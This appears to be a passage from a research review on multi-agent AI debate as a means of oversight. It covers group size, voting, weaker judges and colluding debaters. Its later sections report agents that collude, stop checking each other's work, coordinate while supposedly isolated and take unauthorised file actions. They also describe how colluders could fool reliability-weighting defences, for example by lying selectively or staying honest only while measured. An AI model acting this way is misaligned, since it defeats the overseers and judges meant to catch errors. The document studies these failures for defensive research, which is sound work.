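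## Experiments that vary the number of debaters

The economic theorems cover advisers who gain from what the decision-maker believes. Most experiments with three or more language models leave out that incentive. They study collaborative debate, a line of work that Du and colleagues started in 2023, so the results show the effect of adding honest debaters.

### Groups of three, five and seven

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* varies the group size most directly. It uses 100 questions from each of four sets: MMLU (exam questions with four options), MMLU-Pro (harder ones with ten), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning) and CUAD (yes-or-no questions about contract clauses). Most groups are copies of one model, either GPT-5-mini or a much smaller one (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B). It runs every setting five times.

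Under the simplest decision rule, the debate stops after the first round in which a majority agrees. The table shows the paper's results for this rule, averaged over the four models.

| Questions | One model | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | 71.7% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| **MMLU-Pro** | 53.4% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 56.2% |
| **StrategyQA** | 68.7% | 70.1% | 70.3% | 68.9% |
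| **CUAD** | 72.5% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| **All four sets** | 66.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.5% |

Going from one model to three raises accuracy by about a point, and going from three to seven doesn't raise it further. Groups do better than a single model on the exam questions and worse on the contracts. Differences of a point or two mean little, because accuracy in a single setting often varied by two or three points from run to run.

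On the ten-option questions, going from three copies to seven raised accuracy the most for Phi-4-mini, from 36.4% to 43.2%, although a single copy scored 39.0%. Llama gained more over a single copy, rising from 40.4% to 46.4% with seven. GPT-5-mini scored 82.8% with one copy and 82.6% with seven. The larger groups were also much more expensive to run. On MMLU, seven copies of GPT-5-mini generated 2.3 times as much text as three and 5.7 times as much as one.

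Groups that mixed the three small models did about as well as groups of only Qwen, the best of the three. On MMLU, the mixed groups scored 73.0%, 76.0% and 75.8% as they grew, and the Qwen groups scored 74.2%, 76.2% and 75.8%.

### Votes, consensus and judges

The decision rule mattered little for most groups. Waiting for unanimity instead of a majority changed average MMLU accuracy by less than a point at every group size.

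The paper's own rule stops the debate when disagreement falls below a threshold. It measures disagreement by the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of models giving answer i. The threshold for n models is H<sub>max</sub>(1 − e<sup>−0.14n</sup>), where H<sub>max</sub> is the entropy when all the possible answers are equally common. With four options, H<sub>max</sub> is 2. Three models then need an entropy below 0.69, so a two-to-one split (0.92) keeps the debate going and only unanimity ends it. For seven models the threshold is 1.25, so a five-to-two split (0.86) ends the debate but a split of four, two and one (1.38) does not. With seven models on MMLU-Pro, this rule averaged 57.1%, compared with 56.2% for the majority rule, and the small models wrote 21% to 34% less text.

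Under the judge rule, GPT-5-mini scores every argument on eight criteria, such as the quality of the evidence and the handling of counterarguments. The answer whose backers have the highest average score wins. Because the rule averages the scores rather than adding them, having more backers does not by itself help an answer. The models then argue for a second round, and if the highest-scoring answer changes, a majority vote decides. If all the models agree after the first round, the debate ends without the judge.

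This rule beat the majority rule by about one point on average at each group size. About two thirds of the gain came from Phi-4-mini. With five copies of that model, accuracy on MMLU rose from 60.0% to 68.4%. On StrategyQA and CUAD, the judge made almost no difference on average. When GPT-5-mini judged copies of itself, the gain was never more than 0.8 points.

The judge therefore helped most when it was much stronger than the debaters, whereas in oversight the judge is expected to be weaker. GPT-5-mini answers 90.8% of the MMLU questions correctly by itself, but it reached at most 68.4% when judging Phi-4-mini debaters, because it could choose only among the answers they proposed and could not correct them when they all agreed on a wrong one.

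### Extra answers or extra argument

A larger group produces more answers to count and more arguments to read. To separate these two effects, an experiment has to compare a vote taken before any discussion with a vote taken afterwards. In the experiment on group size, the models speak in turn, so most of them have read someone else's argument before they first answer.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, made this comparison for ten groups of three debaters, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each group answered questions from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics), then discussed them for two rounds. The table shows the results for three copies of Llama.

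| Questions | One model | Vote of three before discussion | Vote of three after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CommonsenseQA** | 57.0% | 63.0% | 58.6% |
| **MMLU** | 55.6% | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| **GSM8K** | 76.4% | 87.6% | 84.2% |

On average, voting raised accuracy by 7.7 points and discussion then lowered it by 3.9. Comparing only the first and last columns would therefore make debate look helpful, when the gain came entirely from the extra answers. Across the ten groups and three question sets, discussion made the vote less accurate in 21 of 30 cases. The largest drop was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Discussion helped some groups, including one GPT-4o-mini with two Llamas, whose accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 88.4% to 92.8%.

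*Debate or Vote* reports the same pattern with five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. One copy of Qwen 2.5 7B had an average accuracy of 72.1%, and a vote on the five copies' first answers raised this to 76.9%. The best of nine versions of debate, which differed in the number of rounds and in who could read whose answers, averaged 73.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Accuracy in these debates generally rose as the number of copies grew from one to five, which the paper attributes mainly to having more answers.

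### Why votes help and when they stop helping

Voting improves accuracy when models err independently. For example, if each of these models has a 60% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of seven is right 71.0% of the time.

But copies of one model share many weaknesses. Suppose instead that the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 60%, but a majority vote of three copies is right 59.4% of the time and a vote of seven 56.2%. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the model has on each question, including a tendency to get it wrong. This may be why larger groups did not help with the contract questions.

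*Debate or Vote* includes a theorem that covers the favourable case. It considers N independent models and K possible answers, where the true answer is the most likely one and leads the next by a margin Δ. Once N exceeds K/Δ<sup>2</sup>, the vote is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)<sup>2</sup>),

which approaches 1 as N grows. With four options and a lead of ten percentage points, the bound applies only to groups of more than 400, so it explains the direction of the effect and not its size in a group of five. If a wrong answer has the lead, the same reasoning makes the vote converge on the error.

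Different models may cancel more of each other's errors than copies of the same model do. Chen and colleagues took pairs of models that were checking other models' responses for mistakes, and calculated how many errors would remain if a perfect judge picked the right member whenever the two disagreed. Errors would fall by 18% to 77% compared with the better model alone. A real judge would need the debaters' arguments to help it work out which member is right.

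### Why discussion alone may not raise accuracy

*Debate or Vote*, by Choi, Zhu and Li, also argues that discussion alone does not change expected correctness. In its model, each member keeps a tally for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of all its marks. In each round, the member reads the group's latest answers, including its own, and adds one mark for each.

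Suppose all five members start with six marks for the true answer and four for a false one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answers are true, so adding them to a member's tally would bring it to nine marks for the true answer and six for the false one, which is still a 60% chance. Luck can raise or lower this chance in any one round, but the average stays the same. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The proof requires that the members whose answers a member reads are, on average, as likely to be right as that member.

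The theorem concerns each member's accuracy, but the group's vote can still get worse. In the example, a vote of five members is right 68.3% of the time before the discussion and 67.5% of the time after one round. By then, all five have read the same answers and hold the same tally, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The model assumes that members count answers and ignore the reasons for them. This excludes the possibility that correct arguments persuade more often than false ones, which is how debate is supposed to help. In the paper's experiments, the average accuracy of the five members stayed almost flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

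Choi, Zhu and Li then tried to make debate favour correct answers. When they prevented members from changing a correct answer, Qwen's average rose above 80%, but this requires knowing which answer is correct. A version that treated the majority's answer as correct reached 76.3%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote.

Argument had a much larger effect in an experiment with logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave groups of models puzzles in which some characters always lie, some always tell the truth and one may do either. The models first assigned a role to every character, then discussed the characters one at a time and revised their answers. Discussion raised the share of puzzles that the group solved completely from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight.

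Discussion may have helped because a model can check an argument in these puzzles by testing whether the roles fit the statements. But some of the gain may also come from working through the puzzle step by step, which a model could do alone, and none of the paper's six controlled comparisons tests this. A stronger model also broke ties.

The same paper increased the group from three models to four. In its regression, adding a model was associated with a 6.6 percentage point increase in the share of roles assigned correctly, but its conclusion calls the effect of group size limited. The comparison cannot separate the effect of group size from that of model strength, because the fourth model was always the strongest one available.

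### Conformity and stubbornness

The puzzles also show how much a model's answer depends on the rest of the group. Wu and colleagues recorded each model's position before every round. Models that began in a correct majority ended the round with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6%. These reversals were rare, but they contributed more to the group's final accuracy than any other kind of change.

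Groups that started without a clear majority finished with higher accuracy, after adjusting for how accurate their members were at the start. This fits the idea that it is harder for a group to reach the right answer when it starts with a wrong majority than when it starts with no majority.

Newer models may have the opposite problem. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two and three models, including GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. These questions have no correct answer, so the experiment measured changes of position rather than accuracy.

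Models ended discussions with their original answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, and adding a third member did not make them more likely to change it.

| Group | Changed answer, two members | Changed answer, three members |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies of one model** | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| **Models from one family** | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| **Models from different families** | 5.5% | 3.4% |

Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly affected what the models said to each other but hardly changed their answers. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, and under hostile ones 10% to 19% did. When Qian secretly told one model to oppose the other's main conclusion, the other changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

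A lively exchange is therefore not evidence that the models are weighing each other's arguments. In one of the rare cases where a model changed its position, the other model had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first had not considered. Qian suggests giving members different information or tools, since models with the same information seldom have anything new to tell each other. Likewise, a debater added to a judged debate will seldom contribute anything new unless it knows something the others do not or has a reason to say what they leave out.

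### Repetition and longer transcripts

More discussion also gives models more chances to repeat themselves. In *Debate or Vote*, when every copy of Qwen could read all the others' answers, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. On simple arithmetic, the group's accuracy fell from 99% in a vote before discussion to 67% after five rounds.

Chen and colleagues looked at what models write when instructed to reach agreement. The most common fault was that one model repeated the other's argument almost word for word instead of checking it. When one model was much weaker, the stronger one often gave up a correct answer for the sake of agreement.

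These experiments suggest that a longer transcript can do harm. However, they vary the number of rounds rather than the number of debaters at a fixed transcript length, so they cannot show how much of the effect of adding debaters comes from length.

### Experiments with a weaker judge

Experiments designed for oversight usually have two debaters, one question and two possible verdicts. Recent experiments by Kenton et al., Carro et al. and Elasky et al. all have two participants. Harrasse et al. used larger teams but did not train them on rewards.

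The results of Elasky and colleagues suggest that a third participant would have to help the judge reject wrong solutions. Their judge decided whether a stronger model's solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle was correct. Where a critic helped, it raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, with the judge accepting a share of them that was 7 to 10 points lower.

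Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, although training might make them more useful. In the two model pairings where debate failed, the judge became much less likely to check the solution once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's objection as testimony. A second critic could still help by finding a different flaw. One who repeated the same objection would probably add little for a judge that checks claims, and might mislead a judge that counts objections.

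### Designs that drop competition

Two recent designs deliberately abandon opposed rewards. One is Chen and colleagues' collaborative debate. Over ten runs of their error-checking task, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.5 using this method, compared with 82.1 in a debate aimed at agreement and 62.1 in a competitive debate. The better of the two models scored 81.0 alone. When GPT-4o-mini was paired with the much weaker Mistral Small, the pair scored 79.4, lower than GPT-4o-mini alone.

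This is also some of the better evidence that models can score higher by arguing than by voting. When Chen and colleagues sampled answers from both models and took a vote, the score levelled off at about 82, even with 28 samples. Collaborative debate scored higher with fewer samples. It also beat repeated sampling of either model when both methods used the same amount of text.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used judges that were weaker than the debaters. It collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In up to five turns, each model looked for the crux, the specific premise or step behind the disagreement, and then either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The judge read the exchange and decided. The table shows the average accuracy of two judges, GPT-4o-mini and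 Gemma 3 4B, across two pairs of stronger models.

| What the judge receives | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| **The question alone** | 19.6% |
| **A debate in which neither side may concede** | 49.2% |
| **Two separate arguments, with no replies** | 57.0% |
| **A collaborative exchange** | 62.1% |

One of the two models was always right, so a judge choosing between their answers at random would score 50%. The debate therefore did not help the judge choose, and reading the two arguments separately worked better. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have worked slightly better than the collaborative exchange, since that model was right on 64.6% of these questions on average.

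The judge also rarely had a disagreement to settle, because the models agreed in at least 96% of the discussions. In a check, GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge and accepted 605 of the 607 answers the models agreed on. When both models settle on the false answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, nothing in the protocol alerts the judge.

The main objection to using either design for oversight is that both assume the models follow the instruction to seek the truth. If training rewarded the models whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, they could earn the reward by agreeing on something false but convincing, much like the two debaters with a bonus for mutual silence. Jiang and colleagues say that ordinary debate is just as vulnerable to dishonest models, which is true if both debaters are dishonest and work together. But if only one is dishonest, an opponent in ordinary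 debate is rewarded for exposing the lie, while a partner rewarded for agreement has a reason to let it pass.

A third model would protect the judge only if it disagreed when the other two agreed on a false answer. The designer would have to reward it for disagreeing when it is right, without rewarding it for objecting to everything.

### The missing experiment

To test what matters for oversight, an experiment would need to train the debaters on rewards from a weaker judge's verdicts, use questions whose answers the researchers know but the judge does not, and vary the number of debaters while keeping the total amount of argument the same. None of the experiments described so far does all three.

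An experiment could fix the total length of each debate at 1,200 words, giving two debaters 600 words each, three 400, four 300 and five 240. The judge would read the same amount in every condition, so transcript length could not explain differences in the results. These group sizes include both odd and even numbers, a distinction that matters in Sornwanee's model. A second version could divide the words equally between sides, because a limit per debater favours the larger side.

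The researchers would also have to set the possible answers in advance. If debaters could choose any answer, a larger group would be more likely to include someone with the right one, and that alone could explain its advantage. Each question could have one true and one false answer, with at least one debater defending each. A separate test with three answers would show whether adding an answer changes the result.

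Several comparisons would then separate the possible causes.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| **The judge alone, and the judge with separate statements from each debater** | The value of hearing more debaters without any replies |
| **Separate statements, and a debate of the same total length** | The value of argument |
| **The same debate before and after training** | The effect of the debaters' incentives |
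| **Separate rewards, and a combined reward for two of the debaters** | The effect of a shared interest between two debaters |

The last comparison creates a coalition through the reward, so it does not need a planted adversary. In the three conditions with separate rewards, the researchers could look for coalitions that form on their own. One sign would be a debater that points out a flaw when questioned alone but never mentions it in the debate.

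Researchers should measure accuracy throughout training, since Kenton and colleagues found that rewards can keep rising while accuracy falls. Each condition would also need several training runs, because a game with three debaters can have several equilibria and different runs may end in different ones.

The experiment would need far more questions than most of the others described here. If the judge is right about 70% of the time, it would take roughly 3,700 questions per group size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points between two group sizes, at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same questions for every group size would reduce this number. The study of three, five and seven models used 100 questions from each set.

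## Experiments with colluding debaters

In most existing tests of coalitions, researchers tell some of the models in a group to argue for a false answer instead of giving them a combined reward. They then measure how often the group adopts the false answer. These tests show how much damage a coalition can do, but not whether rewards would lead debaters to form one.

In an early test from 2024, Amayuelas and colleagues put one persuasive adversary into debates among three models. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowered accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points, depending on the questions. The basic method has changed little since. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), for example, one model receives a plausible wrong answer and instructions to argue for it without checking or hedging. It has the same length limit as the honest models,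 so it cannot gain influence just by writing more.

### Shared and scattered falsehoods

Liu and colleagues used larger groups, in which five copies of GPT-4o answered a factual question using a collection of documents. The agents read each other's answers and revised their own once. A summarising model, also GPT-4o, then read their reports and gave the group's answer. In some runs, one, two or three of the agents were instructed to argue for a false answer. Colluding agents all backed the same false answer, while uncoordinated ones each picked their own.

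The table covers only questions that the group answers correctly when every agent is honest. It shows the share of these that the group gets wrong when some agents are dishonest.

| Dishonest agents among five | Colluding | Uncoordinated |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | 14.81% | 7.55% |
| **Two** | 16.98% | 11.32% |
| **Three** | 28.30% | 11.32% |

The percentages imply only about 53 such questions. Three colluders turned 15 correct results wrong, and three uncoordinated agents did so for 6. Going from one colluder to two changed the count by a single question. A lone agent has nobody to collude with, so the gap in the first row must come from chance or from differences between the prompts. Part of the gap in the last row could have the same cause.

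There are still good reasons to expect a shared falsehood to do more harm. Two honest agents who agree on the truth lose a vote to three colluders, but they win if the other three each name something different. A summariser that weighs the reports can make the same mistake if it treats them as independent. Suppose it assumes that each agent has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and a 10% chance of giving each of four wrong ones. If three agents name X and two name Y, the odds in favour of X are

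(0.6<sup>3</sup> × 0.1<sup>2</sup>) / (0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.6<sup>2</sup>) = 6 to 1.

Three honest agents would rarely make the same mistake by chance, so their agreement would be strong evidence, but colluders can fake that agreement. If the colluders named three different answers instead, the same calculation would favour Y over each of those answers by 6 to 1.

For one question, the agents had to name the top film in a table of worldwide box-office takings. Both honest agents gave the correct answer, *Avatar*. When three colluders all named *Avengers: Endgame*, neither honest agent adopted that answer, but both became unsure of their own. The summariser chose *Endgame* because most of the agents had. In the uncoordinated run, the dishonest agents began with different answers, one of them correct by accident, and then all settled on *Titanic*. The honest agents kept their answer and cited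 evidence for it, and the summariser chose *Avatar* even though most of the agents had chosen *Titanic*.

At most 3.26% of the honest agents who began with the correct answer switched to a wrong one in any version of the test. The colluders succeeded mainly by misleading the summariser, which has the same role as the judge in judged debate. A judge who counts supporters can therefore pick the wrong answer even if no honest debater changes sides.

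More rounds of discussion made no clear difference. Three colluders turned 28.30% of correct results wrong after one round, 26.92% after two and 33.33% after three, but with so few questions these differences could be due to chance.

Collusion did much less damage when the models were stronger. Three colluders made 6.90% of correct results wrong when every model was GPT-5, and 3.28%, or about two questions, when every model was GPT-6 Astra. But the summariser improved along with the colluders. A fairer test for oversight would set GPT-6 Astra colluders against a GPT-4o summariser.

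Fabricated documents did more damage than colluding agents. In another test, Liu and colleagues planted such documents in three of the five collections without changing the agents' instructions. The group then got wrong about 60% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, twice the share with three colluders. The misled agents may have been more convincing because they were sincere and had sources to quote. A single agent working from the fabricated documents did even worse, getting about 82% wrong.

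The group was also much worse at resisting requests for action. When three colluders asked for a file change that the task did not allow, they got an unauthorised action on 96% of questions, although only the summariser could change files. When the colluders only promoted a false answer, the models still took some unauthorised action on 49% of questions.

### Learning which members to trust

In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) propose a defence called Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation. It uses only which answers each model supports or opposes and how often that model has been right before, and disregards the text the models write.

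The experiments used groups of three different models: Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Each member proposed an answer, and in each of two further rounds it could make a new proposal, challenge another member's answer or concede to it. One or two members were adversaries. They were given the correct answer and instructed to argue for the most defensible wrong answer, support each other and blend in. Between 87% and 100% of their opening proposals were wrong, as intended.

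An earlier version of the adversary had an unfair advantage because it repeated its proposal in every round, making about 2.9 moves per question compared with one for an honest member. This repetition alone reduced the accuracy of a simple count to 29%. Stan and Napoletano then rewrote the prompt so that the adversary debated more naturally.

The table compares several ways of reaching a decision. The yes-or-no questions ask whether a claim is true. PubMedQA contains medical research questions to be answered yes, no or maybe, and each MMLU question has four options.

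| Method | Yes or no, no adversary | Yes or no, one adversary | Yes or no, two adversaries | PubMedQA, two adversaries | MMLU, two adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority vote** | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% | 20.9% | 43.3% |
| **A model summarises the arguments** | 71.8% | 56.1% | 48.3% | 22.7% | 66.1% |
| **Vote that excludes members who do no better than chance** | 72.6% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 57.0% | 68.3% |
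| **Weights based on reliability** | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% | 47.1% | 69.8% |
| **Weights based on patterns of error** | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% | 84.0% | 72.1% |
| **Logistic regression on the members' moves** | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| **Reliability estimated without known answers** | 65.9% | 66.4% | 17.8% | 28.2% | 0.1% |

With two adversaries, a majority vote on yes-or-no questions does worse than tossing a coin. The adversaries' arguments often convinced the summarising model, GPT-4.1 mini, even though it is stronger than any of the members.

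A coalition can also persuade the honest member to adopt its answer. On one MMLU question, the honest member correctly chose "relative deprivation" as the explanation for a person's feelings, while both adversaries chose a different theory. After they challenged its answer, the honest member switched to theirs. The group was then unanimous, and both the majority vote and the summariser got the question wrong. The reliability weights still produced the correct answer, because the adversaries' support counted as evidence against an answer.

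Such changes of mind were fairly common. Even with a single adversary, honest members moved to its answer 10.9% of the time on yes-or-no questions and 18.6% on PubMedQA, though only 2.9% on MMLU. Some may have switched just because they found the question hard. Discussion still weakened the defence. On yes-or-no questions with two adversaries, reliability weights gave the right answer 93.3% of the time when applied to the opening proposals alone, but only about 74% when applied to all three rounds.

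### How a false vote becomes useful evidence

To find the weights, the researchers first ask the group questions with known answers. About 25 questions are enough. A member's reliability, r, is the share of its moves that support the correct answer.

On a yes-or-no question, this member says yes with probability r if the true answer is yes, and with probability 1 − r if the true answer is no. Its yes therefore multiplies the odds of yes by r/(1 − r), which adds

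w = log [r / (1 − r)]

to the log-odds. A member with a reliability of 0.8 has a weight of log 4, or about +1.39. At 0.5, the weight is 0 and the member's answer tells us nothing. At 0.2, the weight is

log (0.2 / 0.8) = log 0.25 ≈ −1.39.

A "yes" from this member supports "no" as strongly as a "yes" from the 80% reliable member supports "yes".

Suppose two adversaries each have a reliability of 0.2 (a weight of −1.39) and the honest member has a reliability of 0.6 (a weight of +0.41). If the adversaries persuade the honest member and all three say yes, the log-odds of yes are −1.39 − 1.39 + 0.41 = −2.37, so the probability that the answer is yes is only about 9%.

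This calculation treats the members' errors as independent, which is wrong for a coalition. If the two adversaries always give the same answer, the second adds no information. The log-odds are then −1.39 + 0.41 = −0.98 and the probability of yes is 27%, so the answer is still no, but with less confidence.

The published method sets more cautious weights by comparing each member with the group's average. In one trial, the adversaries had measured reliabilities of 0.21 and 0.29 and received weights of −0.55 and −0.24. The honest member had a reliability of 0.60 and a weight of +1.12. The honest member backed the false answer for one round before returning to the true one, and the method assigned the true answer a probability of 89%.

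With more than two possible answers, knowing that one is probably wrong does not identify the right one. The fuller version therefore learns how often each member gives each reply for each possible correct answer. It might learn, for example, that an adversary usually says "no" when the correct answer is "maybe". On PubMedQA with two adversaries, this raises accuracy from 47.1% to 84.0%. It helps much less on MMLU, where the letters A to D mean something different in every question.

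The fuller version does better on yes-or-no questions with two adversaries (89.2%) than with none (75.8%). The adversaries knew the correct answer and almost always avoided it, so their answers revealed it. A coalition that understood the method would not make this mistake.

### How colluders could defeat the method

The obvious countermeasure for colluding debaters is to lie less often. Stan and Napoletano simulated this by changing a fraction of two corrupted members' moves on yes-or-no questions.

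| Share of moves falsified | Majority vote | Weights based on reliability |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| **40%** | 59.6% | 68.4% |
| **80%** | 34.4% | 80.6% |
| **All** | 16.3% | 91.5% |

Colluders do best against a majority vote by lying every time, but against reliability weights they do best by falsifying about 40% of their moves, which keeps their reliability close to one half and their weights close to zero. The weights still keep accuracy from falling below 68%. However, the simulated colluders falsified moves at random, while real ones could tell the truth on minor questions and lie on the ones that matter to them.

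The method also needs each member to keep the same seat. In another simulation, the two corrupted seats changed from question to question, so every seat had a similar record. When the corrupted members always lied, reliability weights were right only 30.4% of the time. Weights based on patterns of error were right 81.1% of the time, because the patterns showed that every seat was usually wrong. When the corrupted members falsified 40% of their moves, both methods scored about 55%, no better than a majority vote.

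A more serious problem is a member that is honest only while researchers are measuring it. If two members behave this way, the method gives them positive weights, which lead to wrong answers once they become dishonest. Its accuracy was 17%, compared with 37% for a majority vote. Measuring again helps if the new measurements reflect the change in behaviour. Accuracy rose to 45% when a fifth of the measurement period came after the two members had become dishonest, and to 72% when all of it did. But a capable debater might learn to recognise questions whose answers the judge already knows. It could then stay honest on those questions indefinitely, and repeated measurement would not detect its dishonesty elsewhere.

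Without known answers, agreement between members cannot show who is lying, because two honest members and one liar produce the same pattern of agreement as two liars and one honest member. The last method in the accuracy table relies on agreement alone, so with two adversaries it learned to rate the coalition as reliable. The method also has difficulty distinguishing copies of one model, because they tend to be equally reliable.

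### Why the two studies give different results

In Liu and colleagues' test, three colluders among five debaters changed 28% of correct results. In Stan and Napoletano's test, two adversaries among three debaters halved the accuracy of a majority vote on yes-or-no questions. The two tests differ in several ways.

| | Liu and colleagues | Stan and Napoletano |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest coalition** | Three of five | Two of three |
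| **Honest members left** | Two | One |
| **Models** | GPT-4o, GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra | Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| **Decision** | A summarising model | Several methods, including a majority vote |
| **Rounds after the first answers** | Usually one | Two |
| **Source documents** | Yes | No |

The decision method explains much of the difference. A coalition with a majority always wins a vote if it stays united, but a summariser can reject its answer for lack of evidence. When Stan and Napoletano used a summariser on the yes-or-no questions, the number of correct answers fell by about a third, much closer to Liu and colleagues' result. The questions matter too, because the summariser did far worse on PubMedQA, where correct answers fell by more than 60%.

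The number of possible answers also affects whether liars need to coordinate. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so any two liars back the same one without having to agree on it. Liu and colleagues' questions had many possible answers, which made the correct answer more likely to win against liars who did not coordinate. Reducing every debate to two answers removes this protection.

The lone honest member in the smaller groups was probably also under more pressure to conform than two honest agents who could support each other. The effect of extra rounds is harder to assess, because they made no clear difference in one study and reduced accuracy in the other. Neither study varied all of these factors separately, so we cannot say exactly how much each contributes.

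### Collusion without instructions

All of these colluders were following instructions, but agents can also coordinate without being told to. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other. A judge who questions debaters separately therefore cannot assume they are isolated.

Most of the evidence that rewards can lead to collusion comes from settings other than debate. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models set prices for competing sellers and kept them above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues found that adding sellers reduced this collusion, though not steadily. This finding is encouraging, but it may not apply to debate, because a price agreement usually needs almost every seller. A seller who stays out can undercut the rest, whereas two of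 the three debaters in the majority game can win without the third.

Other experiments have pairs of agents check each other's work. Shi and colleagues introduced this setup in September 2026, and *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied why it leads to collusion. In each of ten rounds, two agents each complete a task, exchange short messages and decide whether to accept the other's work. They remember earlier rounds. The rules allow an agent to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log, but the log is too long to send, so the agents should always reject.

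The reward discourages the agents from following the rule. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the actual quality of the work. Because about 87% of the work is correct, accepting work unread earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it earns 1.3. The agents follow the rule at first, but gradually stop as they learn that their rejections were scored as wrong. One wrote in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing".

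Luo and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues tested ten models and found that both agents accepted unread work at least once in 93.6% of runs. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, both agents did so in 82% of rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, 56% with GPT-5.6 Terra and 14% with Gemma 4 31B.

Most of this behaviour is not a coalition in the sense used for debaters. Each agent benefits from accepting unread work whatever the other does, so they do not need an agreement. When Luo and colleagues paired an ordinary agent with one trained to follow the rule, the ordinary agent still accepted unread work in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another ordinary agent. Some pairs openly agreed to relax the rule, but others never discussed it. The experiment is better evidence that a shared reward can train two checkers to stop checking. A critic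 rewarded for giving the correct verdict on a solver that is usually right would have the same incentive to accept work without checking it.

Agents can keep colluding after the rewards for it end. Cahyono let pairs of agents from three different models play until they accepted each other's work without reading it, then told them that rewards had ended. They continued to do so in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds for the three models. Erasing both agents' memories stopped this completely.

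Cahyono also replaced one member of each pair with a new agent that had no memory of the earlier rounds. Without a reward, the newcomer always followed the rule, while its partner kept accepting unread work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. When the reward continued, both agents were again accepting unread work within five rounds in half of the runs with GPT-6-Luna, 13 of 15 with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and all 15 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An honest third debater could likewise block a coalition at first and later join it, if the same reward applied to all three.

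A penalty for accepting unread work had no reliable effect on pairs that had already formed the habit. Luo and colleagues show why penalties can also fail during training. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unread still pays unless λ is at least

(4p − 2) / (1 − p).

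This is about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95, so the penalty has to increase as the agents become more reliable.

The solution is to base the reward on whether the agent had evidence for its verdict, as well as on whether the verdict was correct. An agent that accepts without the log always loses 1, while one that rejects without it earns 0. Once the log has arrived, a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. Training Qwen3.6-27B this way reduced the share of rounds in which both agents accepted unread work from 65.0% to 1.0%, with almost no change in how well they did their own tasks. The method needs a check that the agents cannot tamper with, in this case a program that confirms whether the log arrived. It would be harder to apply to a debate in which someone has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

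Cahyono found that letting the agents send complete logs was a simpler remedy where the rule was the problem. Agents that had been accepting work unread immediately began to check it, and they accepted only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty pieces.

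## Computation disputes with many claimants, in theory and in use

Sending complete logs worked for Cahyono's agents, but the log of a large computation is too long for anyone to check in full. If two parties disagree about the result, a referee can still find out who is wrong by checking a single step. Blockchain systems that hold billions of dollars now rely on this method. Of the systems in use, they are the most similar to a judged debate with many debaters, because anyone can claim a result, some claimants may be lying, and a referee too weak to run the computation has to pick the true result.

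### Settling a long computation with one step

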